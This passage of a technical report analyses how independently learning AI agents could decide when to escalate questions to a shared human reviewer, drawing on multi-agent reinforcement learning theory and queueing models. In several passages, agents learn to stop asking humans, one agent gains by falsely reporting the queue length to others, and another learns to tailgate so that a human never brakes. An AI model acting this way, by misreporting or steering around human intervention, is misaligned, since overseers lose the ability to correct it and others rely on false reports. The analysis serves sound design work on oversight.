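The second condition is that the agents can get from any state to any other through some sequence of joint actions. A queue of questions usually satisfies this, because it fills and empties. But if an agent guesses wrongly and deletes the only copy of a customer database, no action can restore the earlier state. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover irreversible errors, where escalation matters most, unless the agents learn in a simulation that can be restarted.

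An escalation problem with a common reward is weakly acyclic, but the convergence guarantee also requires each agent to see the whole state. In the Dec-MDP of the first section, each agent sees only its own part, so the designers would have to broadcast the queue and every agent's local state. Even this would not be enough to make the environment stationary, as the next section explains.

### How long a phase has to be

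The phases of Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm may need to be very long. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021) calculated a sufficient length in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*. It is inversely proportional to the long-run frequency of the rarest combination of state and own action, because an agent has to try that combination often enough to estimate its value accurately.

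Ten agents with four local states each have 4¹⁰ joint states. With two actions, each agent has to learn values for about 2.1 million pairs of joint state and action, so the rarest pair comes up at most once every 2.1 million steps on average. With three agents, there are 128 pairs. The 8 Q-values per agent in the first section's table were for learners that see only their own state, and this theorem doesn't cover those learners.

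Gao and colleagues also give a bound that doesn't require knowing how often states occur. Let N be the number of agents, A the largest number of actions any of them has, and H the number of steps within which a suitable sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other. The sufficient length then contains the factor

(A / ρ)^(NH + 1)

With two actions, ρ = 0.1 and H = 1, this factor is 8,000 for two agents, 160,000 for three and about 200 trillion for ten. It covers the worst case, in which the agents reach some state only if they all happen to explore in the right way at the same moment. In ordinary work, they may visit the important states much more often. The number of phases needed can also be large, because the bound covers the case where an agent has to search among all its deterministic policies for the right one.

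### Agents that update on different schedules

*Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) removes the requirement that all agents change their policies at the same times. Each agent sets its own phase lengths, between T and RT steps. One agent can therefore change its policy in the middle of another's phase, and the second agent's Q-values then mix experience from before and after the change.

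A shrinking learning rate adjusts to this too slowly. With a rate of 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all tries in the phase. If A changes its policy after B has tried an action 1,000 times, B needs another 1,000 tries before the new experience makes up half of the estimate. The unsynchronised algorithm therefore uses a constant learning rate. At a rate of 0.08, the value used in the paper's simulation, experience from before the change has only 1.5% of the weight after 50 more tries.

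The two agents in the previous section also had a constant rate, and they cycled. They changed their actions as soon as the order of their Q-values changed, whereas these agents wait for the end of a phase. Inertia also makes it possible here for all but one agent to keep their policies through a whole round of updates, so that everyone's Q-values can catch up. The proof groups the updates of N agents into bursts, with at least T/N steps between bursts, and shows that each agent has at most R + 1 chances to change its policy within a burst.

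The guarantee is slightly weaker than with synchronised phases. In a weakly acyclic game, the agents are at an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every late enough step. They may occasionally leave it because a constant learning rate never averages out all the noise. Designers must first choose a small enough learning rate, then make T long enough for that rate and for R.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the algorithm on a game with two agents, two states and two actions, with phases of 5,000 to 15,000 steps. They ran 500 trials from random starting policies:

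| Step | Trials at an equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

The first figure is close to what chance would produce, since 4 of the 16 deterministic joint policies are equilibria. The speed is good for a simulation but would be slow in a workplace. An agent that decided every five minutes of an eight-hour day whether to escalate would need about 417 working days to make 40,000 decisions, and this game is much smaller than any realistic escalation problem.

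Yongacoglu and colleagues also describe earlier results for games that are not weakly acyclic. Under variants of the synchronised algorithm, agents end up in a set of joint policies that they never leave by switching to best replies, though they may keep cycling inside it. In the example with morning and afternoon sessions, that set contains all four combinations, so the result rules none of them out. In symmetric games, by contrast, agents reach an approximate equilibrium if they search at random whenever their policies are not close to best replies. This result could apply to identical copies of one agent that share a reviewer and are each scored on their own task, provided they all see the whole state.

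### Searching for the best joint policy

An equilibrium may still be poor. In the penalty game, Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm can stop where both agents always ask the reviewer and earn 2, instead of agreeing on a file format and earning 10. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) point out in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* that a bad equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, and they modify the algorithm to avoid bad equilibria.

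The agents still see the whole state but not one another's actions, and they still hold their policies fixed for a phase at a time. Each agent now evaluates its current policy with a variant of Q-learning and, at the end of the phase, reduces the result to a single score. It uses the best score from a limited number of recent phases to estimate how well it could possibly do, and this estimate is its aspiration level. An agent that falls short of its aspiration level keeps searching among its policies.

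In the penalty game, two agents that have used the same format for a whole phase remember scoring 10. If both later return to asking, they are no longer satisfied with a score of 2, even though neither could do better by changing its policy alone. An ordinary Q-learner averages over its partner's behaviour and so forgets that 10 was possible. The limit on memory also helps, because scores are noisy and a single lucky one would otherwise keep an agent dissatisfied forever.

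Yongacoglu and colleagues proved that, in team games, the agents' joint policy converges in probability to an optimal one. The result also holds for common interest games, in which rewards may differ but every agent strictly prefers the same group of joint policies to all others. A version for weakly acyclic games reaches an equilibrium, which is the best one if the game is also a common interest game. If the designers fix the aspiration levels in advance, the joint policy converges with probability 1, but the levels must separate the best policies from the rest. For an escalation problem, the designers would have to know, before any team had learned, how well the best team could do.

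An older method, distributed Q-learning, also reaches the best joint policy in teams, but only if the environment is deterministic. Each agent raises a Q-value when a result improves on it and ignores worse results, assuming that a partner's exploration caused them. This would fail for escalation, because these optimistic agents would learn only from the guesses that did no harm and would never ask a human again.

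The main drawback of the newer algorithm is its search through policies. With two actions and the 64 joint states of three small agents, each agent has 2⁶⁴ deterministic policies. The theorem guarantees that the search succeeds in the long run but gives no useful limit on how long it takes. During the search, an agent may spend a whole phase on a policy that never escalates. This is harmless in a simulation but could do harm when the agents serve real customers.

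### Small steps in Markov potential games

Agents can also avoid destabilising one another by changing their policies continuously but slowly. In policy gradient methods, an agent stores a probability for each action in each state. It estimates how small changes in these probabilities would affect its expected reward, then shifts them slightly in the direction that increases it. Learning is independent if each agent does this using only its own reward.

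Leonardos and colleagues proved in 2022 that this converges in Markov potential games. Let Vⁱ(s) be agent i's expected discounted reward from state s. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a single function Φ such that, for every agent i, every state s and every change of i's policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′ while the others keep theirs,

Vⁱ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vⁱ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

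In a team game, Φ is the common value. The reviewer game also has a potential, even though its rewards are separate. Its Φ is 2 when exactly one agent escalates and 0 otherwise. If A switches from proceeding to escalating, A's reward and Φ both rise by 2 when B is proceeding, and both fall by 2 when B is escalating.

The proof uses the fact that the slope of each agent's reward with respect to its own policy equals the slope of Φ. When all the agents improve their own rewards at once, they therefore raise Φ together, as a single learner would. If the steps are small enough, Φ rises at every update. It cannot rise forever, so the agents approach a point where no small change by any of them helps. In these games, if an agent can't gain from a small change to its own policy, it can't gain from a large one either, so this point is a Nash equilibrium. With exact slopes, the number of updates needed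 for an error of ε grows as 1/ε². When agents must estimate the slopes from experience, the proven bound grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 64.

In the reviewer game, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B escalate. The slope is 2 − 4q for A and 2 − 4p for B. If the agents start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, a step size of 0.1 takes them to 0.64 and 0.36. p keeps rising and q keeps falling until A always escalates and B always proceeds. But if both start at 0.6, both slopes are −0.4, and the agents move down together to 0.5. They then stay at this mixed equilibrium, the worst of the three. Identical copies of one AI agent could get stuck this way because they start with identical policies. Differences in their experience would normally prevent this by making p and q differ, since even the slightest gap then widens.

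Also in 2022, Fox and colleagues proved convergence for natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step to how strongly it changes the action probabilities. The agents can use a constant learning rate, but which equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. *The Oversight Game*, a model of an AI agent that can ask and a human who can intervene, relies on the convergence result for Markov potential games.

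A game can have a potential in every state without being a Markov potential game. Suppose that, in the example of the morning and afternoon sessions, the agents receive nothing when they choose their sessions and get their rewards one step later, when the sessions take place. All immediate rewards are zero in the choosing state, and the rewards in the later states are fixed whatever the agents do, so a constant function is a potential for each state. But the choice of session determines which state comes next, and over both steps A still gains by matching B while B gains by avoiding A. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium, so it cannot be a Markov potential game, which always has one. The agents' influence on later states can create a conflict that is not present in any single state. A shared queue also links states in this way, because escalating today adds to the wait tomorrow.

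Rescaling one agent's rewards can also break the exact equality. If designers give B's task twice the weight of A's, B's rewards in the reviewer game double and no Φ can match both agents' gains. Neither agent's best replies change, so the game remains weakly acyclic and the method of frozen phases still works. Every Markov potential game with finitely many states is weakly acyclic, as Yongacoglu and colleagues note in their work on unsynchronised learning, so that method covers a wider range of problems.

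### Agents that hand over one at a time

Many AI agents take turns instead of acting at the same time. For example, a planner passes a task description to a coder, which passes its code to a tester. In *Learning to Hand Off*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how such agents can learn to choose which agent acts next when they belong to different companies and cannot share their internal records. Each agent sees its own private state and a summary of the artefact it receives, such as a document or a conversation.

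Their algorithm, IC-Q, needs very little communication. Suppose the coder works for two steps at a cost of 1 per step and then hands over to the tester. The tester looks at what it has received, finds the highest value in its own Q-table and sends that number back. If the number is 8 and the discount factor is 0.9, the coder's target for "hand over to the tester" is

−1 − 0.9 × 1 + 0.9² × 8 = 4.58

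The coder then moves its Q-value towards 4.58. Li and colleagues describe the message as a single scalar, but in their detailed description the tester returns three numbers: that scalar, the duration and the accumulated reward.

This method is closer to single-agent Q-learning than the others are. Only one agent acts at a time, all agents share the same reward, and each learns from the value of its successor's best option. Their separate tables act as parts of one large table that no agent holds in full, so the agents are not strictly independent learners.

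The theorem limits the average squared error of the Q-values after T updates. The bound has three parts:

- The interface gap measures what the summaries leave out. It is at most proportional to the square of (ε + γ̄Lδ) / (1 − γ̄), where ε and δ are the errors in predicting rewards and next states from a summary, γ̄ is the average discount over one agent's turn, and L measures how sensitive the values are to errors of the second kind.
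- The approximation error comes from using neural networks in place of tables.
- The sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/T, but more slowly if the workflow takes a long time to forget its starting point.

Only the third part of the bound shrinks with more training. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0 and γ̄ is 0.9, the expression for the interface gap equals 1, and the agents can reduce it only by passing on better summaries. Li and colleagues made the summaries progressively coarser in a synthetic test with ten agents, and found a correlation of 0.916 between the measured gap and the resulting loss of value.

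In another experiment, four copies of GPT-4o-mini solved mathematics problems together, as a commissioner, an editor, a thinker and a checker. Each agent chose which agent would act next using only four bits, which recorded whether there was an answer and whether someone had modified it, checked it and judged it correct. On three sets of questions, IC-Q matched the best of four hand-designed workflows, with accuracies of 83.6%, 88.1% and 96.0%. It learned to leave out the checker on the easiest set, where checking introduced errors.

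The theorem covers only agents whose own work is fixed and that learn only whom to hand over to. This suits escalation fairly well, since the reviewer can be one of the possible successors. But the algorithm requires the reviewer to send back a Q-value. People don't keep Q-values, so software would have to learn them on the reviewer's behalf. The theorem also assumes that the sequence of observations and handovers has stable long-run frequencies. A fixed routing rule during data collection would ensure this, but IC-Q chooses successors using Q-values that are still changing.

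The model fits a single pipeline with its own reviewer, but not ten pipelines that share one, because each pipeline's wait then depends on the other nine. If those nine have fixed policies, the hidden queue adds to the interface gap. If they are also learning, the waiting times change over time and the theorem no longer applies.

### Who could enforce the timing

| Method | What each agent observes | How updates are timed | What is guaranteed |
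| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralised Q-learning | whole state, own actions and rewards | all agents freeze their policies for the same phases | an equilibrium, in weakly acyclic games |
| Unsynchronised version | the same | each agent freezes its policy for its own phases, with lengths within a factor of R | an equilibrium with high probability at any late step, in weakly acyclic games |
| Search with aspiration levels | the same | all agents use the same phases | a best joint policy, in team and common interest games |
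| Independent policy gradient | the same | all agents take small steps together | an approximate equilibrium, in Markov potential games |
| IC-Q | a summary of the artefact, own private state, three numbers per handover | one agent acts at a time and updates when it hands over | a limit on the error of the Q-values, if the agents' own work is fixed |

A company that runs all its agents on one platform could enforce common phases. The platform would keep every escalation policy fixed during the week while recording each agent's experience, then install the updated policies on Friday night. It could add inertia by skipping each agent's update with some probability. It would also have to stop agents from learning in other ways, such as by writing notes to themselves about when the reviewer was slow. But a company with this much control could usually pool the agents' experience and train them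 together, so it would have less need for independent learners.

If the agents come from different suppliers, probably nobody can impose a common schedule. The unsynchronised version has weaker conditions, which a customer could write into a contract. Each supplier would have to review its agent's escalation policy at intervals of between a week and a month, and could not change it between reviews. At a review, the supplier would keep a policy that still works about as well as any other. Suppliers would also have to accept random delays to some of their improvements, and the customer would have to show every agent the whole state, including the other suppliers' work.

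All these theorems treat the human reviewer as part of a fixed environment, but no one can hold a person's behaviour fixed. Reviewers answer faster with practice, slow down when tired, and may start approving requests without reading them. Longer phases give the agents more accurate Q-values for a fixed reviewer, but they also give a real reviewer more time to change.

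## Theory: what a shared state or shared signal restores

If the designers broadcast the queue and every agent's local state, as the theorems about frozen phases require, each agent faces an ordinary MDP as long as the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on what everyone sees. While the others are still learning, the agent's transition probabilities keep changing.

The second condition is that the other agents use only shared information. If agent A also uses a private record of how long it waited last week, it may behave differently on two occasions that look the same to agent B. That record is then hidden state for B, however much other information the designers broadcast.

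### What an agent gains by seeing the queue

Suppose B gets a reward of 4 for escalating when the queue is empty, −2 for escalating when three requests are waiting, and 2 for proceeding in either case. B's own requests don't affect later queues, so only the immediate reward matters. If the two queue lengths are equally likely and B can't see the queue, its expected reward for escalating is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, so it always proceeds and gets 2. If B can see the queue, it escalates when the queue is empty and proceeds otherwise, for an average reward of (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

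| How often the queue is empty | Value of escalating, queue hidden | Earnings, queue hidden | Earnings, queue visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 67% | 2 | 2 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The display helps most in the middle row, where an agent without it has no reason to prefer either action. A later section describes the gain Raeissi and Farinelli measured from a visible queue in their boat simulations.

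A visible queue also makes B's estimates more stable. If the other agents change their habits so that the queue is empty 90% of the time instead of 50%, the estimate of an agent that can't see the queue moves from 1 to 3.4, and it has to switch from never asking to always asking. An agent that sees the queue keeps its estimates of 4 and −2. It finds the queue empty more often, but how often a state occurs doesn't change the value of an action in that state.

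### What still changes when the queue is visible

This stability depends on the assumption that only the immediate reward matters. Suppose B has a third option when three requests are waiting. It can work on something else for an hour, at a cost of 1, and then look again. If the queue is empty by then, B escalates and gets 4. Otherwise it proceeds and gets 2. If q is the probability that the queue will be empty, postponing is worth

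−1 + 4q + 2(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

With q = 0.3, postponing is worth 1.6 and B should proceed. With q = 0.8, it is worth 2.6 and B should postpone. B sees the same three requests in both cases, but its best action differs because q depends on how often the other agents will escalate in the next hour. If they learn to postpone as well, they may all come back at the same time, which lowers q again.

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that such effects are stronger when the agents have less information about one another's policies. The effects persist even when agents observe the whole state, which is why the agents in Arslan and Yüksel's work, and in that of Yongacoglu and colleagues, still have to hold their policies fixed for a phase at a time.

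The queue also doesn't show the requests that other agents are making at the same moment. The two-agent reviewer game has a single state, so both agents see all of it, and they still collide. Collisions become more likely with more agents. Suppose ten agents see an empty queue, each has a question with probability 0.2, and any agent with a question escalates it. The probability that none of the other nine escalates at the same time is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. An agent that escalates therefore collides with at least one other about 87% of the time, even though the queue was displayed correctly.

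A platform can avoid this by admitting requests one at a time and updating the display after each. The second agent then sees the first agent's request before deciding. This doesn't help with postponing, because q still depends on what the others will do later.

### Late and false reports

Displays are often out of date. Suppose a question comes up every five minutes and the reviewer takes ten minutes to answer one. The agents escalate whenever the display, which refreshes once an hour, shows fewer than three requests. At 9:00 it shows an empty queue, so the agents escalate all twelve questions in the next hour. The reviewer answers six. At 10:00 the display shows six requests, so the agents guess for an hour while the reviewer clears the backlog. At 11:00 the display shows an empty queue again. The last agent to ask before 10:00 waits about an hour. With a live display, the reviewer would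 answer about as many questions, but nobody would wait more than half an hour.

This example involves no learning. Queueing theorists have studied the same effect in customers who tend to join the shorter of several parallel queues. *Managing Information in Queues* (2016) models customers who see the lengths of two queues after a fixed delay. If the delay exceeds a critical value, the queue lengths oscillate indefinitely. When ten customers arrive in the time it takes to serve one, the model's equations give a critical delay of about 36% of the average service time. *Queues with Updating Information* (2021) studies displays that refresh periodically, which also cause oscillations if the interval between updates is too long. An operator can reduce the oscillations by also reporting how fast the queue lengths are changing, and *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019)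 calculates how much weight to give that rate. So an agent's environment can oscillate even if every policy is fixed. A stale display also adds hidden state, because the agent doesn't know what has happened since the last update.

A display can also be wrong. In the first example, with both queue lengths equally likely, an agent that follows a display with error rate e earns 3 − 3e on average. This is more than the 2 it earns without a display if e is less than one third. A false "three waiting" lowers the agent's reward by 2, and a false "empty" lowers it by 4.

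If designers score agents separately, an agent could gain from a false report. It could tell the others that three requests are waiting, so that they would hold off and leave the reviewer free for it. Designers can prevent this by taking the queue length from the reviewer's ticketing system instead of from the agents.

### When a person overrides one of the agents

People also affect what agents learn by interrupting them. In an interruption, a human takes control of an agent and chooses its action without being asked, unlike in an escalation, which the agent starts. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues studied interruptions in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

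Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, who sits in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. But he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Although nobody interrupts Bob's car, it learns from the interruptions of Adam's car to follow too closely, since Adam then never brakes.

Orseau and Armstrong had already defined safe interruptibility for a single agent in 2016. Roughly, the agent must learn a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. With several learners, what is optimal for one depends on the others, and they may never converge at all. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore ask only that interruptions leave each step of learning unchanged. Let θ be the probability that an agent gives way when a human tries to interrupt it. A system has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions:

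- θ can approach 1 over time while the agents still try every joint action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the state, the agent's action and everyone's current Q-values, the probabilities of the agent's next Q-values don't depend on θ.

The first condition calls for very slow schedules. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that a schedule is sufficient if it shrinks both the exploration rate and 1 − θ in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the agents still explore about 7% of the time after a million steps.

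Joint-action learners that use Q-learning meet the second condition. They record what every agent did, and the result of a joint action is the same whether an agent or a human chose it. Independent learners fail, even in a game with one state and two actions. Agents a and b each get 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. Interruptions force a to choose action 0 and b to choose action 1. Suppose b currently prefers action 1. When a chooses action 0, it gets the reward only if b escapes interruption, explores, and happens to pick 0. With an exploration rate of ε, the probability of this is

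(1 − θ) · ε/2

With ε = 0.1, that is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% with θ = 0.9. The update to agent a's Q-value therefore depends on θ, even though agent a sees the whole state.

Interruptions can reverse what agent a learns. Suppose agents a and b have both settled on action 0. Without interruptions, b chooses action 0 in 95% of rounds, so a values action 0 at 0.95 and action 1 at 0.05. If a human then overrides b with action 1 in half of the rounds, these values move towards 0.475 and 0.525, and a switches to action 1.

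A shared signal fixes this by telling every agent, after each step, whether a human interrupted any of them. The agents then discard the interrupted steps. In the steps that remain, b chooses as it would have without the human, so a's values return to 0.95 and 0.05. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent Q-learners with this signal have dynamic safe interruptibility. However, discarding steps leaves the agents less data to learn from. If humans override each of ten agents in 10% of steps, independently of one another, only 35% of the steps remain.

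The theorem compares single updates with and without interruptions, starting from the same Q-values. It shows that interruptions preserve the dynamics of learning, but it does not prove that learning converges. Agents that would have cycled or settled on a poor equilibrium without interruptions may still do so with the flag. Interruptions can also push agents into some states more often than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that this can tip the agents towards one equilibrium when there are several.

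Discarding steps biases learning if the decision to interrupt depends on the outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the extreme case, in which agents discard every step that leads to one particular state and so learn that the state is unreachable. A milder version could easily occur with a reviewer. In an earlier example, a guess had a 20% chance of causing an error that took 40 minutes to repair, so each guess led to an average of 8 minutes of repair. Suppose the reviewer notices half of these errors and takes over, and the agents discard those steps. Of every 100 guesses, 90 remain in the data, and 10 of them are errors. The average repair time per guess now seems to be only 4.4 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes to get an answer from an idle reviewer, so the agents stop asking.

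The theorem excludes this by assuming that the human decides before the action and that the agents see the whole state. The second assumption is doubtful for human oversight because people often step in when they know something the agent doesn't, in which case the discarded steps would be the hard cases.

Agents also shouldn't discard the steps in which another agent escalated. If they did this in the reviewer game, they would learn about escalating only from the rounds in which they escalated alone, and would conclude that it is worth 4. Both would then always escalate and get nothing. Agents need to learn about congestion, so a flag for it has to be an input to their decisions.

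### Planning from what everyone knows

Agents can do more with shared information if they agree in advance how to use it. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) develops the common-information approach for this. In its model, each agent has a private memory and access to a shared one, to which all agents send part of what they have observed and done. The model covers agents that share everything after a fixed delay, share at regular intervals, or share only their actions.

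The method uses an imaginary coordinator who sees the shared memory but none of the private information. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule assigning an action to each piece of private information the agent might have. Nayyar and colleagues illustrate this with a small one-step problem, which we can adapt to escalation. Two agents both see whether the queue is empty, and each also knows whether its own question is serious. Each agent must choose between escalating and proceeding in four situations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies per agent and 256 pairs. The coordinator can treat the two queue conditions separately. When the queue is empty, each prescription covers two situations, so each agent has four possible prescriptions and there are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A busy queue adds another 16, for a total of 32 instead of 256.

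The best pair of prescriptions for an empty queue might have A escalate every question and B only serious ones. This would prevent many of the collisions that the queue display alone can't. The agents don't need a real coordinator, because each can work out its own prescription from the shared memory. But they all have to do the same calculation with the same model of the environment, so this is planning rather than independent learning.

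When the problem has more than one step, the coordinator faces a single-agent problem with hidden state. It tracks the probabilities of the true state and of everyone's private information, given the shared memory. These probabilities generally depend on the prescriptions. If B knows that A escalates every serious question, B can infer from A's silence that A has none. But if A has since learned to guess at serious questions instead, B will misread the silence. Nayyar and colleagues avoid this by choosing all the policies together, so that no agent changes its rule without the others knowing.

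### How much the agents have to share

Even with a coordinator, the calculation can be too hard. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, proved that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if agents share information but their observations may reveal little about the state. It is also PSPACE-hard if their observations are informative but they share nothing. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe that the hardest of them take more than polynomial time.

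If both conditions hold, Liu and Zhang can find an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time for several standard ways of sharing. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They use a number γ to measure how informative the observations are. For example, a sensor might report the true state with probability γ and a random one otherwise. In their bound for learning, the exponent contains 1/γ⁴, so halving γ multiplies the exponent by at least 16. The base depends on the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, which grow exponentially with the number of agents.

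Their algorithms also have to discard most of the shared history. Two agents with two actions and four possible observations each can produce 64 combinations of actions and observations per step, which makes nearly 17 million possible histories after four steps. Even then, the algorithms find only an equilibrium. Finding the best team policy by the same method involves a step that is NP-hard even with two agents. That step becomes tractable under extra conditions, for example if only one agent at a time affects the state and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.

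Liu and Zhang assume that, given the shared history, the probabilities of the hidden state and of the agents' private information don't depend on the policies that produced that history. This holds if all agents share their observations and actions after one step. B can then work out the likely queue at 10:06 from A's escalation at 10:05, without knowing A's rule for escalating. Sharing past actions therefore keeps B's beliefs about the present correct when A's policy changes, but B's forecast of the queue at 11:00 still depends on that policy.

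*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) lets agents decide what to share, with a penalty for sharing. Its algorithms require each agent to know, before any optional sharing, what the agents who influence it knew and did. This is demanding for agents with one reviewer. A's request delays B, so B would have to know everything A knew when A asked, and a queue display shows far less than that. Without this condition, the problem is PSPACE-hard, because high penalties can stop the agents from sharing the missing information. The choice of what to share must also depend only on what all the agents already know. If it can depend on private information, finding the best policy is NP-hard.

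Other work from 2026 keeps the agents' learning separate and accepts an approximate result. Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, give agents a compressed shared memory and let them all update at once by natural policy gradient. They bound the average amount an agent could still gain by changing only its own policy. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√T over T updates. The other part depends on how much information the compression loses, and more training doesn't reduce it. When that loss is small, this part is proportional to the square root of the loss, so cutting the loss a hundredfold reduces this part only tenfold. The theorem assumes that each agent knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than the average under its current policy, which real agents have to estimate.

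One of Yang and Doan's simulations closely resembles the reviewer game. Two transmitters share a channel, and both get a reward of 1 if exactly one of them transmits. Agents that used only their current observation failed to learn, while agents with a two-step memory did better. That memory held both their own past and the other agent's observations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing observations.

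Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, prove that some agents can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium without sharing anything, using only their own recent observations and actions. The resources required don't grow exponentially with the number of agents. The result mainly requires independent transitions, meaning that agents affect one another only through rewards. The rewards must also have a potential function, and old observations must quickly lose their relevance. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies a similar separation for agents with distinct objectives, and lists congestion as one way rewards can link them.

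A queue that carries over from one period to the next violates this condition. Designers could restore the condition by clearing the queue at the end of every period. An agent without an answer would then have to move on exactly as if it had received one, with the loss counted in its reward. This might suit short tasks of equal length, but not a checkout that stays broken until someone repairs it.

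Agents can also share information only when they need to. In *Generative Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Policy Optimization* (Bozkus and Mitra, 2025), mobile transmitters learn separately until at least one of them measures strong interference. Each then estimates the joint state and sends its Q-values and costs to a leader, which updates a joint table. Bozkus and Mitra bound the probability that these estimates are wrong. The overhead of sharing grows only in proportion to the number of transmitters. A team with one reviewer could similarly start sharing when the queue passes some length, though agents that rely on a leader's table are no longer independent learners.

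### Choosing what to share

| What agents share | What it repairs | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue length and other states | what an action is worth now | future queues and simultaneous requests |
| Past actions | which joint action led to a reward, and what the present state probably is | what the others will do next |
| A flag for interruptions | estimates distorted by human overrides | changes in the other agents' policies |
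| Current policies | how likely a collision is now, and what the next queue will probably be | how those policies will change |
| Times of policy updates | when old experience stops being a good guide | what the new policies are |

Sharing past actions lets an agent in the reviewer game see that it gets 4 for asking alone and 0 for a collision, but it still has to predict whether the other agent will ask this time. Shared update times are most useful when they let the agents freeze their policies during the same phases.

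Sharing policies comes closest to solving the problem of changing behaviour, but it gives each agent many more Q-values to learn. In a team of three agents with four local states each, the other two agents each have 16 possible deterministic policies if they act on their own local states alone. Adding both policies to the full state raises the number of Q-values an agent needs from 128 to 32,768. The agent would also need to know the others' learning rules to predict how their policies will change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a less demanding alternative called fingerprints, which are short summaries of the others' progress, such as how many updates they have made and how often they explore. Companies that supply competing agents may still not want to reveal these summaries.

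Showing agents the queue length requires far fewer Q-values. If the displayed length ranges from 0 to 10, an agent with four local states and two actions needs 88 Q-values, compared with 8 without the display, however many agents share the reviewer.

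## Theory: stable learning that still sends too many requests

Agents that see the queue can learn correct Q-values and settle into a steady pattern but still overload the reviewer, because each agent's reward doesn't include the delay it causes others. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, calculated how much a group can lose from this.

### A queue that every arrival can see

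In Naor's model, customers arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single server handles them in order of arrival at an average rate μ. Each customer sees how many others are present and either joins or leaves for good. Service is worth R, and each unit of time in the system costs C. Here, the customers are agents with questions and the server is the reviewer. An agent that leaves acts on a guess, so R is how much better an answer is than a guess.

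Sources count the queue differently. Here, we include the agent whose question the reviewer is answering, and a limit of n means that the system never holds more than n agents, so an agent joins if it finds n − 1 or fewer. Naor counts this way, as does Hassin and Haviv's book *To Queue or Not to Queue*. *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process*, which extends Naor's analysis to other arrival patterns, applies the limit to the number of agents a newcomer finds, so our limit of five is four there.

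An agent that finds i others expects to spend (i + 1)/μ in the system, so joining is worth

R − (i + 1)C/μ

With R = 5, C = 1 and μ = 1, this is 4 for an agent that finds nobody there. It falls by 1 for each agent already there, reaching 0 when there are four and −1 when there are five. Naor assumes that an agent with nothing to gain or lose joins, so the self-interested limit is 5. In general, the limit is the largest whole number that does not exceed Rμ/C.

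Independent learners can learn this rule without the difficulties described in earlier sections. Nobody can overtake or withdraw, so an agent's wait depends only on the agents already ahead of it. *On the price of anarchy in a single server queue* (2016) describes the self-interested threshold as a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. The value of joining at each queue length stays the same while the other agents learn, so the single-agent convergence theorem applies as long as every queue length keeps recurring.

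### The limit that is best for the group

Let ρ = λ/μ. With a limit of n, the long-run probability of finding i agents in the system is proportional to ρⁱ. If qₙ is the probability that the system is full and L is the average number of agents in it, the group's total benefit per unit of time is

λR(1 − qₙ) − CL

If λ = 0.8 and the limit is two, the probabilities of finding zero, one and two agents are in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.64. The system is full 26.2% of the time and holds 0.85 agents on average, so the benefit is 0.8 × 5 × 0.738 − 0.85 = 2.10.

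| Limit | Questions accepted per unit of time | Average number in the system | Total benefit per unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

Self-interested agents lose about 15% of the possible benefit. They do no better than if the reviewer turned away every question that arrived while another was pending. Learners might not always join when they find four others, because their estimates would fluctuate around zero. The total would then lie between 1.78 and 1.95.

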